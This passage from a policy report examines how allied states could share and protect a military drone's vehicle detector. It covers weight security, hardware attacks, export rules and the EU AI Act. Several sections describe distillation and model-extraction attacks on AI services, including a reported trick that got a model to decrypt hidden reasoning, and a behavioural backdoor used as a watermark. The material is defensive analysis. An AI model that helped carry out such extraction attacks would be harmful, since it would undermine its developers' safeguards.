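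B therefore has to protect the detector before anyone starts to copy it. Several of the SL3 measures don't depend on size:

- Few people. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to a model's weights. B's developers need to fine-tune the detector and test it, but most of them can do so through software that never hands them the file.
- Few copies. RAND warns that a forgotten copy with weaker protection can undo everything else. For the detector, that could be a backup, a test engineer's laptop or the disk that carried the file to C.
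- Decoys. B can store a file that looks like the detector and that nobody has any reason to open. If someone does open it, B learns of the intruder, perhaps before the real file is gone.

RAND also recommends developing sealed hardware modules that hold a model and give out only its answers. A module for the detector would probably be easier to build than one for a trillion-parameter model, since the detector already runs on a drone's small computer.

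### Protecting the detector on a captured drone

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that appeared largely intact. C should likewise expect to lose a drone whose computer still works.

C can encrypt the detector on the drone's storage, but the drone has to decrypt it to run it, so the key must be on board too. If the key is in ordinary storage, the enemy will find it next to the file. Alternatively, the ground crew can load the key into the drone's working memory before takeoff and store it nowhere else. The key then disappears when the power fails, which protects the model if a crash breaks the battery, but not if the drone glides into a field with the battery still connected. Even after a power failure, the key may be briefly recoverable, because in 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that memory chips keep their contents for seconds after losing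 power, and for minutes if someone cools them. Keeping the key only in memory also means that if the drone's computer restarts in flight, it can no longer run the detector.

#### Recent breaks of secure hardware

The other option is to keep the key in secure hardware, such as the trusted execution environments that A considered when it chose a form of access. In 2025 researchers broke several of the leading products with cheap equipment. Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues built a $50 device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to defeat protections from Intel and AMD. Another team's attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that newer servers use to prove they are genuine. With those keys, an attacker could persuade A that a rigged server was safe, and A would then send that server the model's decryption key.

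Both attacks need physical access to the machine, and the manufacturers exclude attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. That exclusion is reasonable for a server in B's guarded data centre, but an enemy with a drone in its laboratory has the physical access these attacks need.

The smaller chips that drones usually carry have flaws too. In 2018 Kate Temkin published a way to take control of Nvidia's Tegra X1 as it starts up. The chip ran the Nintendo Switch games console and a computer board that Nvidia sold for robots and drones. Nvidia could not repair chips already sold, because the faulty program was in memory that nobody can rewrite.

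C should therefore treat secure hardware as a way to delay extraction. If the enemy needs four months to extract the detector and C replaces it every three, the enemy gets an outdated version. But C won't know how long the enemy needs, so it can't rely on any particular replacement schedule being fast enough.

#### When a drone should wipe itself

C can also have the drone destroy the model. The fastest way is to erase the 32-byte key, which makes the encrypted file unreadable. This is also more reliable than overwriting the file, because flash storage often keeps old copies of data where ordinary software cannot reach them.

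Deciding what should trigger the wipe is harder. Suppose that in 1,000 flights, 200 drones lose their link for more than five minutes and the enemy captures ten. A drone that wipes itself whenever it loses the link protects the model in those ten cases at most, but loses its detector in about 190 others. The enemy could then disable the detectors on C's drones just by jamming the radio. A better rule requires several signs together, such as a lost link, no movement and a position outside the area where C's crews recover drones. It will miss some captures, such as when the enemy catches a drone in a net and switches it off at once.

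### Copying a model through queries

An attacker with query access sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. To distil the vehicle detector, an attacker needs aerial images but no annotators, because the detector draws the boxes. An hour of video at 30 frames a second yields 108,000 labelled frames, although many are nearly identical. In 2019 Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues made a reasonably good copy of a commercial image analysis service for about $30.

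The copy has different weights from the original and is often less accurate. It can still save an enemy the work of building a detector and serve as the substitute in a transfer attack.

#### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed the exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, and more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

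Later figures were larger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, the average account sent about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy corporate customer could easily match.

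These counts and attributions are still the company's own claims. Anthropic based the earlier ones on network addresses, request details and, in some cases, other companies' observations, which outsiders cannot check. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also accuses six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and MiniMax. This adds some weight, but the US government has its own interest in the dispute and may have relied partly on data from the US companies. China has rejected the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

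Independent evidence is stronger for one method, which targets the hidden reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users but did not disclose how many succeeded. Independent researchers had carried out a similar attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not repeat it after the companies responded.

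OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the attackers got around the company's encryption without breaking it, by finding a program with permission to decrypt and making it decrypt for them. An enemy who captures a drone can try the same thing, since the drone's own software has to decrypt the detector.

Both companies report that their defences have improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against an earlier model and 0.2% against a newer one with updated safeguards. OpenAI's result comes from an internal test, and neither company's result shows how good a copy an attacker could still make from ordinary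 answers. An attacker needs only ordinary answers to imitate a vehicle detector.

#### Limits for a repository

Unlike these companies, B has perhaps 20 known users, so it would immediately notice thousands of new accounts. If C needs 5,000 images to compare the detectors, B can limit C to that number and return boxes without confidence scores. C could still train an imitation on 5,000 answers, but it would probably be weak. The limit matters more against an enemy who steals a C analyst's password than against C, which will get the weights anyway if the trial goes well.

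NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. B should not do this to a partner. If B's software mistakenly flagged C's analysts, C would evaluate the detector on falsified results and might deploy it on drones. Blocking the account and calling C is safer.

C has to guard its records too. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have purchased logs of other people's conversations with AI models, which lets them distil a model without querying it. Anyone who stole C's archive of drone footage with the detector's boxes drawn on it could distil the detector in the same way.

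### Finding out who leaked a model

A watermark is a hidden mark that shows who made a model. A fingerprint, as used here, is a mark that differs for each recipient, so it also shows whose copy leaked.

A could mark each recipient's copy of the detector using 64 large groups of weights. For each recipient, it generates a random secret code of 64 ones and zeros, then shifts the average of each group slightly up for a one and slightly down for a zero. If a copy turns up later, A can read the code by comparing the groups with those in its unmarked original. If fine-tuning has flipped a fifth of the digits, about 51 of the 64 still match the right recipient's code. An uninvolved recipient's code would match about 32 digits by chance, and would match 51 or more only about once in a million cases.

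Tests support the idea as long as nobody tries to remove the mark. In 2017, Yusuke Uchida and colleagues put a watermark into the weights of an image classifier, and it survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the parameters. Addad and colleagues likewise describe watermarks as detectable even after retraining, though Thales itself develops watermarking. In 2022, Nils Lukas and colleagues tested a range of published schemes against deliberate removal and found none robust in practice. B's honest fine-tuning will therefore probably leave A's mark readable, but a skilled thief can probably erase it.

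A can also hide the mark in the model's behaviour, for instance by training the detector to label an odd pattern as a bus. A could then recognise its model without seeing the weights. But this is technically a backdoor, so the repository's scanner may flag it. A would have to tell the operator about the pattern in advance, and each person who knows it could reveal it.

Fingerprints also have limits as evidence. If B makes the marked copy for C and keeps a duplicate, a leaked file with C's code could have come from either of them. To reduce this ambiguity, the repository's operator could add the code and delete its own copy after delivery. Fingerprints don't help when an intelligence service steals a file and keeps it to itself, because A never gets a copy to examine. They are most useful when a file appears in public or when a partner passes it to someone else.

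### Responding to a leak

Addad and colleagues advise partners to settle in advance who must be told, what each country may share and who leads the response. Investigators from A may have no legal right to examine C's computers, so C needs people who can do it locally. The partners can agree on five steps:

1. Establish what leaked. The operator uses the version record to list the exact file, its ancestors and its descendants, and everyone who holds one. A leak of B's version also exposes much of A's release version.
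2. Tell the partners. C may want to keep quiet about a lost drone, either from embarrassment or because its position would reveal an operation. The agreement should therefore require C to report the version and the time of the loss within hours, but not the place. If the suspect is an insider, the operator should tell only a few named officers at first.
3. Assume a white-box attacker. Until they have evidence otherwise, the partners should act as if the enemy can read every weight. C stops treating an empty frame as proof that no vehicle is there, and B and A check what the file could reveal about their images.
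4. Replace the detector. If A retrains the same architecture on the same images, many of the enemy's disguises will probably still work. A can check by building 100 disguises that fool the leaked version and trying them on the new one. If 90 still work, C has gained little, and A should try another architecture and newer images.
5. Record what nobody can recall. This includes the file itself, any model card or test report that leaked with it, and the copies that partners cannot account for.

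These steps begin only when somebody notices the leak. RAND reports that most operations by highly capable attackers go undiscovered for years. The partners should therefore replace the detector on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong. If they release a new version every six months, a file stolen at a random time stays current for three more months on average. But C has to repeat its tests on each new version, so the interval depends on how much testing C can do.

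### When a partner leaves

If C leaves the arrangement, the operator closes C's accounts, stops sending it updates and cancels any keys that C could use to read new files. The operator also asks C to delete its copies and confirm the deletion in writing. Addad and colleagues describe governance tools that let a contributor withdraw data or models with "complete and verifiable removal from collaborative environments", but the operator can verify removal only from its own servers.

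C also takes knowledge with it, since its officers have read the test reports and may remember which nets and decoys fool the detector. If C leaves on good terms, A can let C's copy grow out of date. If C has joined A's enemies, A should respond as it would to a theft and make sure the new version doesn't have the weaknesses described in the old reports.

#### The limits of machine unlearning

If B leaves and wants its 3,000 images out of the detector that C flies, the simplest solution is for C to go back to A's release version, which was not trained on B's images. C would then lose the improvement in snow and forest. If all three had trained one model by federated learning, A and C could retrain it from scratch without B, which would take little compute for a detector of this size.

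Partners can also prepare for one of them to leave. In a method that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, developers split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If B's images are all in one part, the partners can remove the images' influence by deleting the model trained on that part. But the drone has to run several detectors on every frame, and each detector has learned from fewer images.

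When a model is too expensive to retrain, machine unlearning can adjust its existing weights to remove specific knowledge, but the model may keep more of that knowledge than it appears to. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods on language models. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models still held 21% of the knowledge that the researchers had tried to remove. After compression to four bits per weight, they held 83%. Partners who compress a model for use on a drone should therefore test the compressed file, as well as the original, for data that was meant to be removed.

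B also could not confirm the unlearning by inspecting the new weights. Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that weights alone cannot prove unlearning, because training on different data could have produced the same weights. B would have to rely on the training record. Even successful unlearning changes only the new file, and every older copy still contains what the model learned from B's images.

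### A drone of country C captured intact

Suppose one of C's drones loses its link and lands in a field behind enemy lines. The last images show soldiers running towards it, and the battery is probably still connected. C cannot tell whether the drone wiped its key.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | C's drone commander | Sends a wipe command in case the link returns, looks up which version and which keys were on board, and reports the version and time of loss to the operator |
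| First day | Repository operator | Cancels the drone's keys, lists the related versions and tells A and B |
| First day | C's drone commander | Tells crews that disguised vehicles may now go unseen, and sends drones with thermal cameras to the most important areas |
| First week | A and B | Compare the file with the list of images they cleared for release, and build disguises on it to test the replacement |
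| After that | A, B and C | Train, check and install the replacement |

The damage depends heavily on decisions C made long before the flight. If every drone uses the same key, the enemy can read the next update as soon as it obtains the file, so each drone needs its own key. Each drone should also carry only the public half of B's signing key, which lets it check B's signature but not forge one.

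C can keep flying its other drones, because the enemy needs time to extract the detector and prepare disguises, and most vehicles that C sees in the following days will not be disguised. But C does need to replace the detector quickly. Suppose training, checks and quarantine take six weeks, and C's crews can then update 20 of its 200 drones a day. The last drone gets the new version after 52 days. If A and B have a spare detector with a different architecture that has already passed the checks, updating all the drones takes ten days. The spare has to stay off the drones until it is needed, and preferably off the server that holds the current version.

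The wipe may have worked, leaving the enemy unable to read the model file on the captured aircraft, but C will probably never know whether it did. The operator should therefore permanently mark the version as exposed and refuse to let any member install it again, including a country that joins years later and finds it in the catalogue.

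## Clearing a model under export control and secrecy rules

The spare detector that A and B keep for emergencies is useful only if they can legally send it to C on the day C needs it. The transfer must comply with both export controls and secrecy rules. Export controls are laws on which goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may receive them, while secrecy rules govern who may see classified information. Different offices usually administer them, so A's export authority can approve a transfer that A's security authority forbids.

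### Why an upload can count as an export

Export law now covers files as well as physical goods. Under the EU's regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, a company exports software if it electronically sends it or makes it available to someone outside the EU. British law also controls electronic transfers. So if A puts the detector in a catalogue from which C can download it, A may need a licence even before C downloads anything.

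Under US law, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export". If A were the United States and the repository's operator there employed an engineer from another country, giving her the password could be an export.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that authorities find such transfers much harder to see than shipments of goods, and need specialised audits to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. A repository's download log would help an auditor, but it would not record any copies B makes afterwards.

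The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for military items, contain a narrow exception for encrypted data. The State Department explained in the Federal Register (2019) that sending or storing unclassified technical data through foreign infrastructure is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it. The intended recipient must be authorised to have the data, and nobody may give a third party the means to decrypt it (FindLaw, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*).

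An American contributor could therefore keep an encrypted detector on a server in B without a licence. But the repository's operator has to open the file for the admission check, and the exception no longer applies once the operator can do so. The contributor then needs authorisation to share the detector with the operator as well as with the partners.

### How SIPRI classifies models and data

Most Western export lists follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on what to control and leave each member to apply the lists. The lists have no general entry for trained AI models. SIPRI explains that a model, its algorithms or its training data may instead be controlled as "software" or "technology", and each category has its own test.

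Software needs a licence if it is on a control list, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and can take the form of plans, formulae, manuals or "models". The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that "models" was already in the US definition by 1996, so the word does not prove that the drafters had AI in mind.

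Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that got that item listed. Both categories generally exclude public-domain material.

The Wassenaar munitions list covers software in entry ML21 and technology in ML22. ML21 includes software specially designed or modified to let equipment that is not on the list perform the military functions of equipment that is. C therefore cannot assume that its detector is uncontrolled just because it runs on a commercial drone.

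SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. The table applies that approach to the vehicle detector. The results are judgements for this example, and an export authority could disagree.

| Part | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public architecture | No control | It is in the public domain and has many civilian uses |
| A's unlabelled images | Probably no export control, though they may be secret | Raw images do little until someone selects and labels them |
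| A's labelled images | Possibly ML22 | The choice of vehicles and labels shows a military purpose |
| A's weights | Probably ML21 | A trained them to find military vehicles from a military drone |
| B's version | Probably ML21 | B modified the weights for the same purpose |
| Test report | Possibly ML22 | It contains information that helps others use or improve the detector |

#### Why states reach different answers

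Suppose a company sells a detector that counts cars for traffic planners, and B fine-tunes it on 500 pictures of tanks. A strict authority would call the result software modified for military use, while a lenient one could argue that drawing boxes around vehicles is an ordinary civilian function and that the drone flies just as well without it.

The dual-use list controls certain drones because of how long they can fly and whether they can take off in strong gusts. A vehicle detector contributes to neither, so under the "required" test it would probably not count as required technology for those drones. Most munitions list entries have no such performance criteria and depend mainly on whether the item was designed for military use. The same 200-megabyte file could therefore be controlled under the munitions list but not the dual-use list.

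SIPRI attributes part of the disagreement to missing norms. Treaties require governments to refuse exports for chemical or nuclear weapons, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires them to weigh the risk of serious abuses. But states have not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to need stricter licensing.

Catch-all controls fill some of the gap by requiring a licence for unlisted items that are going into weapons of mass destruction or, in some cases, to a military user in a country under an arms embargo. They would rarely affect a transfer among A, B and C, but they could stop any of the three from sending even a public base model to an embargoed country's military.

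SIPRI proposes that states publish their interpretation of the two tests, add control-list entries for particularly sensitive AI, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk users. It also warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt civilian trade. For a repository, published interpretations would probably help most, because each partner could predict how the others will apply the tests before it trains a model.

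### National rules compared

The table shows how four sets of rules would probably apply to a military vehicle detector. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones.

| | US: ITAR | US: EAR | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing office | State Department | Commerce Department | Export Control Joint Unit | BAFA, the federal export office |
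| Coverage | Models on the US Munitions List | Models outside that list | ML21 or ML22 in the national list | The equivalent entries, 0021 and 0022 |
| Quicker route for partners | The AUKUS exemption; a separate one for Canada | Fewer licence requirements for Australia and the UK | Open general licences, including one for AUKUS | General licences for some military transfers |
| Passing it on | Needs US consent | Often needs US consent | Depends mainly on what the end user has promised | Often needs German consent under the end-use declaration |

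The EU's dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, but each member decides on its own arms exports. Even a transfer of the detector from Germany to France can need a licence if the detector is a military item. An EU directive requires members to offer general licences for some of these transfers, including transfers to one another's armed forces. Most dual-use items can move within the EU without a licence, so whether a model counts as a military item matters more to a European repository than whether it crosses a border within the EU.

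Passing on a fine-tuned model is hardest under ITAR, because a foreign product that contains an American military item stays under US control, however small the American part. The EAR are less strict, and for many destinations they don't cover a foreign product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. That rule is harder to apply to models than to machines, because B's fine-tuning may have changed all 50 million weights slightly, and nobody can say how much of the resulting model's value still comes from A.

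#### The model-weight rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of the most powerful AI models under the EAR. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that this was still the policy.

The vehicle detector was never close to the threshold. If A passed its 6,000 images through training 300 times, at about 500 billion calculations per image, the total would be

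6,000 × 300 × 5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10¹⁷

or about one hundred-millionth of the limit. A threshold based on computing power is meant to catch models with broad abilities. The detector is sensitive because of what it recognises, so its status would depend on the older tests even if the government revived the rule.

### The AUKUS exemption

Suppose now that A is the United States, B the United Kingdom and C Australia. They can use an ITAR exemption that took effect in September 2024 and that the State Department finalised in December 2025. The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, removes the licence requirement for a transfer if it meets five conditions:

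- The transfer is to or within the physical territory of the three countries.
- The sender and recipient are government departments, registered American companies, or British and Australian "Authorized Users" that the governments have vetted.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- Its value is below the level at which the government must notify Congress, and the deal does not set up foreign manufacture of significant military equipment.
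- The sender includes the required statement about where the item may go.

By the time of the final rule, more than 700 British and Australian entities had become Authorized Users, according to the Federal Register (2025). The State Department compared three months of licence requests for the two countries with its exclusion list. About 18% would still have needed a licence, and the department processed those in 16.6 days on average. These figures cover all kinds of defence trade, so they don't show how the rules would affect AI models.

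The list excludes some missile technology and classified systems, for example. It also excludes certain anti-tamper technology, which can protect models on drones, if that technology is sent by itself. The exemption can still cover equipment that already has it installed. An American company might therefore be able to send Australia a finished drone computer with this protection but need a licence to send the protective component separately. Britain and Australia keep their own exclusion lists, and the State Department expects that the three lists will never match perfectly. B would have to check the British list before sending its version back.

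#### Deployment and retransfer

The limit to three territories is awkward for drones, since Australia may want to fly them at an exercise in Poland. The final rule added a second exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' forces elsewhere, provided the equipment originally left the United States with a licence or other approval. Contractors can use this exemption only if they have a contract with those forces and either work within them or operate alongside them. The exemption does not allow Australia to give Poland a copy.

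If Canada, as country D, asks Britain for the detector, the United States must authorise the retransfer. The State Department says in the Federal Register that this requirement also covers items produced from technical data exported under the exemption. B's fine-tuned version would therefore very probably still need American consent.

One commenter asked for an open general licence that would let Britain or Australia decide on such requests from NATO and Five Eyes countries. The department refused, saying Congress meant the quicker procedures only for trade among the AUKUS countries. Canada gets faster decisions on direct exports from the United States, with deadlines of 30 days for licences linked to government agreements and 45 days for others, but these deadlines do not apply to retransfers. It might therefore be quicker for Britain to send its version back to the United States, which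 could export it directly to Canada if Britain agreed.

### Ukraine's check on British users

Britain's access to Avengers Labs shows that a country can apply export control even when its data never leaves the country. LB.ua reports that each British company must pass Ukraine's export-control check and submit a proposal that satisfies both countries' defence ministries. Checking companies before they get access makes sense because Ukraine cannot take back what their engineers learn.

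A company that passes the access check will probably need a separate decision before it can take its model home, because models from such projects need their own export permit. British rules may also apply earlier, when a company uploads its own military model from Britain to a server in Kyiv, since the upload is an export.

### Secrecy markings and disclosure approval

An export licence does not permit anyone to disclose classified information. According to the eCFR text, the AUKUS exemption can cover classified items, but the sender must still follow its country's security rules.

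The basic principle among allies is originator control, which means the country that produced a piece of classified information decides who else may have it, even after sharing a copy. If A sends B a secret image, B cannot show it to D without A's permission, even if B trusts D. National caveats state who may see the information. An American document marked NOFORN may not be shared with foreign nationals, while one marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" may go to Australia and the United Kingdom but not to Canada.

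These markings combine badly when many countries contribute to one model. If a model must respect every restriction on its data, only a country that appears on all the lists can receive it. Suppose A's images may go to A, B, C and D, and B's images only to A, B and C. B's version cannot go to D. With 20 sources that each admit 90% of the members, chosen independently, the chance that a given member may have the joint model is

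0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12%

Pooling more data can therefore produce a better model that fewer partners may use.

Before sharing a secret with a foreign state, a government must also approve its disclosure. In the United States, officials need explicit authorisation and an information-sharing agreement, according to an answer to Congress reproduced in FAS's *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*. Britain has a comparable step, known as Form 680 after the form companies submit to the Ministry of Defence.

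Approval can cover less than the whole file. Between 2007 and 2011, the US Missile Defense Agency obtained three exceptions to disclose classified information about missile tests to Russia, but only orally and visually, under controlled conditions. Russian representatives attended two of the tests. A could similarly let D's officers watch the detector work on recorded footage without giving them the weights or the test report.

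Approval can also cover only one country's part of a joint product. The British Prime Minister's Office announced in August 2026 that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information about the UK components of the SCALP long-range missile. B could likewise clear its snow and forest images for release, but that would not clear A's contribution to the same weights.

#### Whether a model inherits the classification of its data

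American rules require people who copy, paraphrase or generate classified information "in new form" to carry over its classification. A trained model could fit that description, but the rule developed around documents, and an officer cannot compare 50 million weights with the training data the way they would compare a new text with the old one.

The cautious solution is to give the model the highest classification of anything in its training data. This rule is easy to apply and does not depend on the leakage tests, but it could make the detector unusable. If one secret image made the whole model file secret, C would have to store and move the file as secret material, clear its technicians to handle it, and then fly it over enemy ground, where C expects to lose some drones.

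Officials could instead classify the model by what it reveals and can do. A could then release a detector if tests showed that nobody could recover anything sensitive from it, although the tests may miss something. This approach would also cover models that the simpler rule overlooks. For example, A could train a detector entirely on public photographs and still want to hide that it recognises a new enemy launcher through camouflage.

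The two approaches conflict less over the release version, because its training images are cleared and give no reason to classify it higher. Officials can then focus on what the detector can do. The cautious rule makes more sense for a private version trained on secret images, since that version does not need to leave A.

### When a supplier state withdraws access

Permission can also end after a partner comes to depend on it. The US controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025 had different causes, so a risk register should treat them separately.

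#### The controls of June 2026

The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice.

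The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was the danger of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

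The legal basis was also controversial. According to Mayer Brown, the government relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, yet applied the requirement to all foreign persons worldwide. It also treated remote access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

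On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Europeans objected to unequal treatment and dependence. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could match these two and preferred that it secure access through contracts, investment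 in data centres and credible trade threats.

The treatment of remote access matters more to a repository than the length of the shutdown. If the government applied the same reasoning to a vehicle detector, an American contributor might need a licence to let C query the model remotely, as well as to send C the weights. Lifting the order ended the controls on two models but did not settle whether that reasoning was lawful.

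#### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after a public argument between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy at the White House. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Trump had doubts about Zelenskyy's commitment to peace. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, said the Ukrainians had brought the pause on themselves. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

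The pause also affected material held outside the US government. The American company Maxar said the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that provided its satellite images. British newspapers reported that Washington had told allies not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine, which would have been an ordinary use of originator control. France's defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, responded that France would keep providing its own intelligence.

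The US government withdrew access in 2025 to put pressure on the recipient, whereas in 2026 the allies lost access because of a danger it saw elsewhere. Better vetting of C's users might protect C from a withdrawal like the one in 2026, but not from one like that in 2025. A local copy of the weights helps in both cases, provided that C can maintain the detector without A. Intelligence loses its value within hours or days, while a detector may work for months before new vehicles and disguises make it unreliable.

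### The permissions chain for the vehicle detector

In the general case, A, B, C and D have ordinary export and secrecy rules and no special exemption. "Authorities" in the table means both the export office and the security office.

| Step | Who must consent |
|---|---|
| A uploads its release version and model card | A's authorities, and anyone who gave A images on conditions |
| B downloads the detector | A's authorities, which should name B, the purpose and any right to modify it |
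| B fine-tunes it | The owners of B's images, and A if its terms do not already allow changes |
| B sends its version to C | A's authorities for the retransfer, and B's for their own export |
| C flies it at home | Nobody further, if this is the use that A and B approved |
| C deploys it abroad or hires a foreign repair company | A and B, unless their terms cover this, and perhaps C's authorities |
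| D asks for B's version | A's and B's authorities, and C's as well if the copy comes from C |

A's permission for B to fine-tune the detector therefore does not allow B to share the result. B should request permission for both at the start. Otherwise, it may spend months training the model on snow and forest images and never be able to give it to C. If C is likely to deploy abroad, the request should also name the possible regions.

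When D asks for a copy, the route determines how many offices have to agree. If C sends the file, six do, two in each of A, B and C. If the repository delivers it from B, only four do. Suppose that all the offices start at once and each has an independent 90% chance of answering within 30 days. The chance that they all answer in time is 0.9⁶ = 53% through C and 0.9⁴ = 66% from B. If the offices instead work one after another and each takes 30 days, D waits 180 days through C or 120 days from B. With a new version every six months, D could wait 180 days for a detector that the others are about to replace.

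A may also refuse, perhaps because it fears D would pass the detector to a country A distrusts. B can then offer D a detector built from a public model and B's own images, which does not need A's consent. Strict retransfer terms protect A's work, but they encourage B to build the next version without A. Some European arms makers already advertise products as free of American controls.

#### Fixes that would shorten the chain

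General licences would remove most of the export decisions. A and B could approve in advance any transfer of the detector among a named group of countries, for stated uses. Only the two security offices would then have to decide on D's request, and the chance of an answer within 30 days would rise from 66% to 81%. The AUKUS exemption already removes much of the licensing among three countries, but the State Department's refusal to extend it shows that governments may not want to give up control over transfers to a fourth country.

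A common release marking would handle the secrecy decisions. Each version would carry a machine-readable list of the countries that may have it. When B registered its version, the repository's software would keep only the countries that both A and B permit. If D were on that list, it could download the file at once. D would still have to ask for approval unless each country accepted the marking as a real disclosure approval, with an officer responsible for the entry.

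Agreeing on a classification guide before training begins would help. For instance, the guide could treat a detector trained only on cleared images as unclassified unless it recognises a vehicle on a restricted list. A and B would then know which images and labels to leave out if they wanted D to receive the model. The guide would not authorise the model's release, but it would make officials less likely to mark the same file differently.

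All three fixes weaken A's ability to judge each request on its merits, and A cannot recall the weights if it regrets the decision. One reasonable compromise would be to notify A of every new recipient and give it ten days to object. C would need an exception for replacing a leaked version, because it can update all its drones with the spare in ten days and waiting for objections could double that time.

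The legal approval should also cover future versions that stay within stated limits, such as covering the same vehicle types and using only cleared images. Each new file would still go through the admission check. Before C relies on any of these permissions, it should ask A and B to agree in writing that withdrawing them will stop new deliveries but leave C free to use the copies it already holds.

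## Reconciling national laws on how a model may be used

In the running example, A approved the detector for surveillance, B retrained it, and C now wants to use it to guide strikes. Export and secrecy approvals determine who may hold the file, so C can have all of them and still have no right to use the detector this way. International law, C's own statutes and military policies, and any conditions that A attached limit what C may do with it.

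### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. A private company that trains a detector for an army is therefore exempt, but a defence ministry that uses AI to sort applications for civilian office jobs may not be.

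The word "exclusively" causes difficulties for a shared repository. Suppose B is an EU member and its border police find the detector in the catalogue. According to recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a military system comes under the act when someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public security purposes, and that user must make sure it complies. If A offers the detector for both military and police work from the start, A must make it comply. In either case, B's army can still use it for defence without following the act, so one police user does not bring every copy under civilian rules.

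The act's duties depend on what a system is used for. Using a detector to count trucks in a flooded valley would probably bring few duties. A detector used as a safety component in road traffic management would count as high-risk, and one that border police had retrained to find people crossing a frontier probably would too. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, those systems will need documented training data, risk management, logs and human oversight. An agency that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the duties of a provider, the act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed. B's border police would then need to document A's training images, which A may have good reason not to show them.

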